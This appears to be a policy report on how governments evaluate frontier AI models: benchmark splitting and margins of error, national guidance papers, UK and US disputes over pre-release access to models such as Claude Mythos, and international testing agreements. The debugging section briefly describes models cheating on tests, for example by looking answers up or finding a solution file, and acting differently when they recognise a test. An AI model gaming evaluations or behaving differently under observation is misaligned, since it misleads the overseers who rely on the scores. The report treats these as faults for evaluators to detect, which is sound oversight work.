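If evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts may suit those questions but work less well on others. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They recommend splitting the questions into an exploratory set of about two to five, a tuning set with 70–80% of them, and an evaluation set with 20–30%. Nobody should look at the evaluation set until tuning is finished.

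#### An illustration with 200 questions

An evaluator might, for example, split a benchmark of 200 questions into an exploratory set of 5, a tuning set of 150 and an evaluation set of 45. Staff read the model's answers to the exploratory questions to see how it behaves. They use the tuning set to compare prompts and settings, then run the final test once on the evaluation set.

Suppose the model answers 27 of the 45 correctly, or 60%. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

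1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 45, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the model's success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the margin would be only about 3 points.

Suppose a second institute tests the same model in the same way on a separate set of 45 questions. Chance affects both scores, so the margin for the difference between them is larger, about 20 points. One institute could report 50% and the other 70% without either having made a mistake. In the pilot exercise, the institutes found two faulty settings after noticing a gap of about six points. With 45 questions, they would have had little reason to investigate a gap that small.

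The suggested percentages are therefore a problem for small benchmarks. If the evaluator had used 45 questions for tuning and 150 for the final test, the margin would have been about 8 points, but the prompts might have been worse. The members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and note that very large benchmarks don't need such a large share for tuning. They don't offer a similar exception for small ones, where the evaluation set is most likely to be too small. They do recommend calculating in advance, where possible, how many questions a test needs. For a margin of 5 points at a score of 60%, an evaluator would need about 370 questions in the evaluation set alone.

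Two institutes can make their scores easier to compare by using the same questions, so that any remaining differences come from the set-up or from randomness in the model's answers. But those scores would show only how well the model did on those questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls this "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", which is how well the model would do on similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also tested a more elaborate statistical method on the results of 22 models. It often gave narrower margins of error than the usual methods, but it relies on more assumptions about the questions.

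### Running the test and finding faults

The members advise evaluators to begin with small runs, fix any problems, and start the full test only when the set-up works. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the tested model and of any automated judge. For each run, they should record the model version, the provider, all the settings and the exact code version. A label should show whether each log comes from a trial or the final test.

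Debugging continues throughout the test. For advice on reading logs, the members refer to the paper that British and American testers wrote together. They want evaluators to look for three problems in particular:

1. A model may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and use another model to search the logs for cheating.
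2. A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Evaluators should report any comments that suggest this, but a model can be aware of the test without mentioning it.
3. A fault in how the provider runs the model may make it perform worse than it should. The members suggest checking whether results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores or other evaluations.

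In the third check, an exploratory set of five questions can reveal garbled answers, but it can't reliably detect a moderate loss of ability. A healthy model that normally gets 80% of such questions right would still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Using the developer's scores as a reference also makes the test a little less independent, because evaluators may look harder for mistakes when their results differ from those scores.

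The glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down their research approach and objectives and have them approved before testing. Preregistration would make it harder to choose a favourable scoring method after seeing the results. The members had discussed the idea after their pilot exercise but did not include it in the main steps of the guidance.

### What the members left out

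The guidance covers a narrow range of tests. The members excluded AI agents, although they say many of the practices also apply to agents. They also left out safeguard tests, studies of human uplift, expert assessments of specialised skills, and tests of a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). The guidance has no advice on building new tests or interpreting the results of existing ones.

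These omissions matter a lot for dangerous capabilities. A government could use the guidance to measure a model's knowledge of biology. To judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government would also need to find out whether the model makes a novice more likely to succeed, whether its safeguards would block the request, and what score should cause alarm. In cybersecurity, the institutes' main tests use agents, so the guidance covers them only in part.

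The members can reply that simple automated tests are useful for screening. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the European Commission's research service, recommended reserving more rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that exceed a set capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Under that approach, the guidance would help with the initial screening.

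But screening works only if it rarely misses a dangerous model. Suppose the expensive tests begin at a score of 70%, and a model would answer 75% of all such questions correctly. On an evaluation set of 45 questions, it would score below 70% more than one time in five and would not be tested further. Poor prompts would raise that risk. The advice on elicitation and margins of error may therefore be the most valuable part of the guidance for safety, even though the members wrote it for automated tests in general. An evaluator who followed it would at least know that a score just under the threshold does not justify ending the tests.

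The guidance covers only part of what regulators need outside evaluators to be able to do. The European Commission invited experts to a 2026 workshop on qualifications for evaluators of models with systemic risk, and looked for experience in areas such as capabilities, propensities, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests with access to a model's internal workings. The guidance does not cover most of these areas, but it may help evaluators show that their capability tests are valid and reproducible, as the EU's Code of Practice requires.

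Other documents fill some of the gaps. The members refer readers to work by METR on agents and by the research organisation RAND on uplift. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST followed it in November with a draft guide to measuring uplift. Evaluators can use all of these, but the ten members have not agreed on them as a common standard. The AI Security Institute reports that the members plan to work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

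The members will probably find it harder to agree on how to test agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to new research on agent reliability, and the members list scaffolds, safe test environments and reliability among the issues their first document doesn't address. Interpreting the results may be harder still, because ten governments can agree more easily on how to calculate a margin of error than on how dangerous a model may be before someone should delay its release.

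### Inspect and Moonshot

The guidance recommends using existing testing software and names the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot at three steps. Both programs send questions to a model, handle errors and record the results, and both come with many public benchmarks. Evaluators who use them write less code and so have fewer chances to make mistakes.

National institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, while Moonshot also serves companies that build products on AI models. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, explains how to test an application for five common risks before launch and links to Moonshot.

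Software can spread a testing practice faster than a written guide can. When an evaluator runs someone else's benchmark code, that code contains many decisions, such as how much text the model may produce, how to recognise a final answer and what to save in the log. An institute can adopt these decisions without negotiating an agreement or asking a developer for permission. Institutes with few engineers benefit most, because they get a working set-up that larger teams have already tried.

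This also gives the software's developers some influence over everyone else's results. If the UK institute changes a default setting in Inspect, scores may change wherever testers install the update, which is a good reason to record the exact version of the code. Having two programs also makes it easier to notice a fault in one.

### The Canadian paper on what to share

Several members also published papers on the questions they had left open in February. The Canadian and Singaporean papers appeared on 8 July, and France published one too. The Canadian institute mentions a fourth, by the AI Office's safety unit, on the opportunities and risks an evaluation might address.

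The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. How much to reveal depends on the audience:

| Audience | What evaluators can share |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, methods, model version, settings, margins of error, limitations and conflicts of interest, but no details that would assist misuse |
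| Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to repair |

The paper uses an example to show why every report should include margins of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, the intervals overlap, and the second model may not really be better. If both models answered the same questions, evaluators can get a clearer answer by comparing the results question by question.

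If a question set contains instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, evaluators should withhold it from the public and instead describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. They should also keep some ordinary questions private, so that developers can't train their models on them. The Canadian institute suggests that members of the Network could look after such questions. It admits that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce such contamination much, and that withholding that many would make the test harder for others to repeat.

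In July 2026, NIST launched a programme in which outside experts submit question sets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without releasing the questions for training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

The Canadian paper goes further on jailbreaks than the Network's joint documents. It proposes that evaluators could securely send jailbreak methods to trustworthy parties with a role in making models safer, and it names the Network's members as examples. This would let institutes warn one another about specific weaknesses. The paper doesn't explain who would approve a transfer, or what happens if an access agreement with the developer forbids it. The AI Office is also a member of the Network, so such reports could reach a company's regulator.

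The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of reporting for biological tests, based on discussions among the developers that belong to the forum. These developers and the Canadian institute both accept that some audiences should see more than others, which could make it easier to write reporting levels into future access agreements.

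### The French and Singaporean papers

INESIA, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, wrote about what to do when time, money, expertise or access is limited. According to the AI Security Institute, it advises evaluators to start with the decision the test will inform, and to ask who will make it and which results would change it. It then advises them to run a light test first and investigate further if they find a signal. This addresses a question the Network's guidance leaves open, because the members couldn't say which steps evaluators should prioritise when they can't do them all.

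INESIA's approach avoids spending weeks on results that nobody will use. Its weakness is that the light test may find no signal only because the evaluator gave the model too few attempts or too little computing power. For a serious danger, a negative result from this test should therefore count for less than a positive one. The AI Office has worked on the same problem as a regulator. The European Commission's *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) introduces a paper the office co-authored on how tests can provide useful information about risks without placing an excessive burden on companies.

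The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers complete products, which may include filters, a memory, company documents and tools as well as the model. A model that invents facts might make up a historical event, but in a customer-service chatbot the same fault could produce a refund policy that doesn't exist. If the chatbot can act as an agent, it might also pay the wrong refund or falsely claim to have paid one.

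Singapore recommends testing a product through the same channel that customers use, with all its filters and tools in place but isolated from live systems. The test questions should resemble real work. For a product that writes medical notes, summarizing doctor-patient conversations is a more suitable test than answering multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should check the steps an agent took as well as the outcome. If the agent has to follow a fixed procedure, they can check the exact order of its actions. If it may choose its own route, they should check whether it reached the important milestones.

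The Singaporean paper also advises on how good a result has to be. Some failures are unacceptable however well the product does otherwise, and the company must fix them and test again. In other cases, evaluators can compare the product with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. Such comparisons suit a company choosing a chatbot better than a government worried about a new danger, because there may be no earlier version or similar product whose risk the government already accepts.

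Experience from Singapore raises some doubt about the Network's decision to begin with existing benchmarks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) describes a pilot project in which 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in products for outside users. Most often they used question sets made for the particular product. The Network's members expect new evaluators to start with automated tests and existing benchmarks, but businesses may soon need advice on building their own.

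Tests made for one product are also hard to compare with tests made for another. The Singapore institute lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards that keep the necessary context. The Network's members will face the same problem when they write guidance on agents. If they prescribe one test environment, scores will be easier to compare but may reveal less about how agents behave elsewhere.

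## Access to unreleased models in 2026

At the start of 2026 the UK institute was still testing leading American models before their release, but the British government rarely said which ones. In January an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy later made it hard for outsiders to tell when British access stopped and when it resumed.

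### The British test of Claude Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave the model to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the UK institute also got early access. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

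The institute published its results within six days of the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network without human help, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Two days later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited the test in an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes the finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre were due to discuss the model at a meeting on threats to the financial sector.

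Kendall said at the end of April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). She was offering experience in testing, but Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos.

### What the EU could see

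EU governments had much less information. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how Mythos worked from talks with Anthropic but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was already talking to Anthropic about the Code of Practice, but The Decoder got no answer when it asked whether the office had access to Mythos.

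In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quoted a comment that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", whereas the UK institute had a proven record. Legal status may matter as much as reputation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. However, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing for access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

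European officials could read the UK institute's published results, but neither side has disclosed any transfer of the unpublished material, such as transcripts, that the AI Office would have needed to check those results.

The EU AI Office's power to demand access began in August, too late for the first Mythos test. It might not have helped much with later versions either, because a developer that offers a model only to American organisations can argue that the model falls under the AI Act's exemption for models not yet on the EU market.

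### The American agreements of May

The US institute meanwhile gained access to more developers, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the institute's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda.

The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. They also support testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks to judge a model's knowledge. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to NIST, specialists from other parts of the government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of American agencies. A developer can thus reach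 much of the American security establishment through the institute.

NIST's 2024 announcement of the first agreements included a role for the UK institute, but its May 2026 announcement mentions no foreign partner.

### Limits on foreign users in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of the most advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the order asks developers to submit a model up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. British testers would then have to wait for the Americans. The Associated Press described the review as taking place up to a month before public release, which would let the UK institute test a model at the same time. RUSI also reads the order as giving the Americans access before other partners, and adds that a classified threshold determines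 which models it covers.

Ten days later, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a less powerful, limited version it had just released. The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government worried that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Anthropic thought the concern did not justify the order but complied by taking both models offline for everyone, according to WTOP News' *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026).

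The UK institute had already tested Mythos and Fable. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the wording of the American order covered foreigners, including British testers, so it could have stopped further work.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported. According to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, only approved US government organisations and Glasswing participants regained access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 returned to general release the next day with extra classifiers.

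The episode worried the members of the Network, who met in Seoul in July. Delegates asked to receive relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Washington could provide that information without sharing a model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to a group of US organisations. The company left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

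Some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an account of the Financial Times report, adds that nobody had confirmed this.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the clearest official account in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. The UK had therefore lost its special position but had not been singled out. De Zoete also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Mint, he said "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. In the published extracts from the letter, he does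 not say whether the US government had intervened.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In June, the same office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

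An unnamed American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American testers had finished testing each model before the UK institute received it.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Spokespeople for the president, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had spoken to technology executives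 (NDTV Profit).

The only model that Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, while the request that Politico reported concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His example therefore did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation, but he warned that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

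| Point | Who reported it | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times | De Zoete confirmed it |
| The US government asked Anthropic to exclude the institute from that release | Suspicion among British officials, reported by the Financial Times | No government has confirmed it |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Politico | Unnamed American and British officials confirmed it, but neither government did so publicly |
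| The institute lost access to more than one model | Implied by Politico's report | Ministers had not confirmed it by 12 October, according to The Indian Express |
| The White House withdrew its request | Telegraph | Narayan said talks had secured access; the White House did not immediately comment |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Confirmed |

The length of the interruption is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request must have come before the first report, and the decision to withdraw it before the second. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between the launch and the report of the reversal, and Narayan did not say whether the institute had received that model.

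### Influence without a change in the law

The UK institute depends on developers' consent, so a developer that withholds a model breaks no British law. The US government doesn't need a new law either, because it can ask the developer, which has many reasons to agree.

The Commerce Department's order in June, which shut off Anthropic's models, gives companies one reason not to refuse a request in September. The Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. RUSI adds that developers on good terms with the American security establishment may win valuable government business.

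The administration may also control access more directly. In August, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners who received their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. If CNBC's sources are right, the UK institute needs permission from both the developer and the US government to access such a model, and it has an agreement with only one of them.

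Anthropic may have had its own reasons for starting with American customers, so none of this proves that it withheld Mythos 5.1 against its will. Outsiders can't easily tell a commercial decision from a political one when neither the company nor the government explains it.

### The American reason and the British reply

Press accounts differ on the American reason. According to Mint's summary of the Politico report, the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US *systems* were secure before partners received the models. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard says the administration wanted to make sure the *models* were secure.

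The first version is more persuasive. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to every government that uses the software, and each additional organisation with access makes theft or misuse a little more likely. A country that repairs its systems before anyone else has the model avoids that risk. The time for repairs may be short. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote in an open letter that China's models were only months behind the best American ones.

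The second version is a weaker reason to exclude British testers, because finding flaws in safeguards is part of their job. In 2025 they helped both companies fix serious ones. If an American review finished before the British one started, that help would not be available when it was most useful.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. It has some evidence for this, since many organisations in both countries run the same software. Narayan said in October that two government pilots using advanced AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If Britain has to wait for a model, it will start fixing such flaws later. But the American government could accept that the danger is shared and still want a few weeks' head start. The disagreement is mainly about how long the head start should be and what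 allies should learn in the meantime.

### A legal duty to give access

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a dedicated UK regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's criticism that the UK's AI safety institute has strong technical skills but depends on voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie reminded the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough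 (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

A duty under British law would be most useful against an informal request from the White House. A developer could reply that the law left it no choice, and it would risk a penalty if it complied with the request. Under a formal order like that of 12 June, the developer would face contradictory British and American legal requirements. A developer with its headquarters, staff and largest market in the United States would almost certainly obey American law.

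The developer could also avoid a British duty by not offering the model in Britain. No organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so a law that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it. Parliament could extend the duty to every new model from any company that does business in the country. Some companies might then delay other products in Britain, or show testers only as much as the law required.

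Trust would also suffer, because developers are likely to be more open with testers who can't punish them. Having a separate regulator would preserve some of that trust if the institute didn't share its findings with the regulator. But the Ada Lovelace Institute sees the lack of a link between testing and enforcement as the problem.

On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with evaluations, and offered its expertise to other countries. The announcement did not include a British requirement for companies to hand over models.

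### A written protocol with the United States

A protocol between the two governments would deal more directly with what went wrong in September. The published summary of their 2024 memorandum does not cover who tests a model first or how long a partner must wait. A protocol could limit the length of the American review, set a date when British testers may start, and require a period of notice before either side restricts access. It could also require the Americans to pass on urgent warnings while the British wait.

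The second tester's start date would matter most. If the American review took the full 30 days and British testers then got the 20 business days suggested in the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to hold the model back for about eight weeks. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, so the second tester would probably get a few days or nothing. If British testers could start on the tenth day of the American review, both teams would finish in a little over five weeks, and the Americans would still have the model to themselves for more than a week.

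Such a document would normally not be binding, and the US government could abandon it as quickly as it changed its mind in June and October. The right people would also have to sign it, since the Commerce Department signed the 2024 memorandum but the September request came from a White House office. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the administration has not published its framework for reviewing models. The British could hardly plan their work around a review whose scope depends on a classified threshold unless the Americans told them the threshold.

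A protocol would still be worth having. Narayan attributed the October outcome to conversations, and outsiders can't check whether either side is keeping to what was said in them. With written terms, the British government could at least show Parliament when the other side had departed from them. But a bilateral deal would not help South Korea, Canada or the EU. The delegates in Seoul wanted advance notice for all the institutes, which might be easier to negotiate because it would not involve access to models.

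### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute should also do more work that doesn't depend on early access, which the US government can't stop by speaking to a developer. The institute could turn Inspect into the standard testing tool for companies as well as governments, and help set the requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. The institute could also lead research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions.

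The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge. Ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, because supporting a testing industry would go beyond its current role as a research body. The institute would also have to avoid overloading its technical staff.

More seriously, work on older models can't provide early warnings like the April letter to businesses, which was based on a test of a model that the public couldn't use. Computer Weekly reported the institute's estimate that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months. At that rate, a tester whose newest model was eight months old would be studying a model about a quarter as capable as the current leading ones. The institute's methods would probably get worse too, because its staff learn what to test for partly by working with the newest models.

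Britain is also spending £1.6 billion on its own AI companies and hardware, and a group of industrial firms plans to design a British frontier model. If they succeed, the institute would have at least one developer whose consent the US government could not easily influence, but British officials could not use that developer's model to find out what the next American model could do.

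## New agreements and the recognition of results, 2026

The September dispute showed how far British testing depended on decisions made in Washington. During 2026 the British government also made or renewed arrangements with Australia, Canada and Norway, and agreed to launch a wider partnership with the EU. All four cover or could cover AI testing, but the published terms give neither side a right to the other's unpublished findings.

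### Four texts compared

The table draws on the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* and two Cabinet Office documents, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. For the EU, it relies on the paragraph quoted in *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* by techUK, a British trade association.

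| | Australia, 25 May | Canada, 13 October | Norway, 12 November | EU, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Memorandum of understanding | Renewal of the 2024 partnership | Joint statement of intent | Plan for a digital partnership, to launch in early 2027 |
| What the two sides exchange | Information on capabilities, testing practice, research findings | Regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods | Testing practice, knowledge of capabilities and risks | Nothing yet |
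| Joint evaluations | Joint research on how to test, but no promise of joint tests | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations | No mention | No mention |
| Staff exchange | The memorandum will "open the door" to it | "Exploring" it | No mention | No mention |
| Channel for secret material | No mention | "Appropriate Five Eyes channels" | No mention, though the two national cybersecurity agencies handle cyber matters | No mention |
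| Legal force | Normally none for a memorandum | Not specified in the announcement | Expressly none | Undecided |

The Australian memorandum has the clearest research aims. According to the Australian Government, the two institutes intend to study ways to measure, test and manage risks together, and to support the Network. The Australian institute was still being set up when the ministers signed the memorandum, so most of the useful knowledge would at first have come from London. Charlton, who signed for Australia, later said the institute was operating and already testing the most powerful models. If it continues this testing, it will have its own findings to share.

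Canada's text is the only one that provides a way to share secret material. Canada and the United Kingdom already have procedures for handling each other's secrets as members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. However, the new wording on staff is weaker than the old. In 2024 the British and Canadian governments promised to arrange secondments, and now they are "exploring" exchanges. The earlier promise may still stand, since the new text builds on the old one, but after more than two years there is still no stated number of people or start date.

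The Norwegian statement commits the ministers to explore collaboration in "potential areas", including the sharing of testing practice, so on a strict reading even that exchange is only a possibility. It also mentions joint testing of AI-enabled defence systems, but testing military equipment has little to do with evaluating models for danger. The statement explicitly creates no rights or obligations, and everything in it depends on each side's laws, policies and resources.

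The EU text is the vaguest, but it could matter most because the AI Office is the only one of these partners with power over developers. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), the leaders agreed to a partnership in areas that "could cover" AI security and safety. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reported that the partnership's structure and function were still unsettled, and quoted the leaders' wish to cooperate while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". That phrase suggests that the two sides would exchange information, but that neither would be bound by the other's tests.

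The same summit produced firmer deals in other areas. The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* reported that the EU and the UK had finished negotiating a link between their carbon markets, under which each would recognise the other's emission allowances. They aim to apply it from 2028. So the two sides are willing to recognise each other's documents when they know what those documents represent. An AI test score is harder to interpret in this way because it has no unit comparable to the fixed quantity of emissions that a carbon allowance represents.

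### What a formal channel would need

None of the four texts sets out how an institute would send a partner a sensitive finding. Officials would have to settle at least six matters first.

They would need named contacts who can receive a warning at short notice and have the authority to act on it. The Norwegian statement names the ministries that will coordinate the work, which is enough for planning meetings but not for an emergency. The World Internet Conference's November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), recommends specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating a case, and deadlines for responding. It proposes these for incidents such as cyberattacks, but they would suit a dangerous test result equally well.

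Rules on classification and storage would cover who may read a report, where the recipient keeps it and when they delete it. They should also cover whether the recipient may share it with others. Intelligence services normally ask the originator's permission before passing material on, and the UK institute needs a similar rule because it has so many partners. Otherwise a developer might agree to let Canada see a finding and later discover that a regulator has it too.

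Even with secure handling, an institute still needs the developer's consent to share what it knows about a model, because much of that is the company's commercial secret and Five Eyes procedures are designed for state secrets. A standing permission in the access agreement would be better than asking each time, when the developer could refuse to release the most embarrassing findings. The permission might let the institute tell named partners which model has a serious weakness and how serious it is, while sharing the transcripts would still require separate approval.

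The channel would also need a deadline for testers to warn their partners and a set period for the partners to keep the warning confidential while the developer fixes the problem. Without the confidentiality period, developers would have good reason to oppose the deadline.

A common report format would make the finding usable to its recipient, who needs to know the model version, the depth of access, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and the margin of error. The World Internet Conference adds that evaluators should separate a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Governments can easily confuse the two when they share results. If the UK institute tested a version that never refuses, a partner who missed that detail might think the public product would help a criminal just as readily.

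Finally, partners need a rule for handling conflicting results. Singapore and South Korea, for instance, got different results on which of three agents was the most accurate. Two governments could agree in advance to rerun a sample of each other's tasks, exchange transcripts, and let both results stand until they find the cause of the difference. If the tests concern a severe danger, they might act on the more alarming result in the meantime. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, so they should also agree on how long the precaution lasts.

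Partners could practise all this with an invented finding, which would not require any developer's permission. The World Internet Conference points to the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise of April 2026, in which several countries rehearsed their response to a health emergency and tested how they shared information. A similar exercise would quickly show whether the named contact could open the file.

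### From shared methods to mutual recognition

Cooperation on testing can go through four steps, each of which asks for more trust than the one before.

| Step | What it requires | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Common terms, compatible software and full records of settings | The Network's July guidance, shared testing tools |
| Sharing results | The developer's consent, a secure channel and a common format | Published reports, plus private exchanges of unknown extent |
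| Dividing the work | Agreement on who tests what and by when, and access to the partner's evidence | Separate but complementary British and American tests in 2024, shared work in the Network's exercises |
| Mutual recognition | Agreed quality standards, checks on the tester, and a law or policy that lets an authority rely on a foreign result | No published arrangement among these bodies for advanced models |

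Dividing the tests between institutes is already a serious commitment. If the UK institute tests a model for biological dangers and leaves cyberattacks to the US institute, it has no cyber result of its own if the US result arrives late or not at all.

Recognition goes further, because an authority accepts another body's result instead of running the test itself. It may recognise the measurement, the conclusion, or both. A measurement might be that the model completed 12 of 40 tasks with a particular set of tools and budget. A conclusion is a judgement that the model is too dangerous to release or that its safeguards are good enough.

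Recognising another body's measurement requires comparable methods. In the Network's pilot exercise, two settings were enough to distort Singapore's score. The July guidance reduces this problem for simple automated tests, but not yet for tests of agents.

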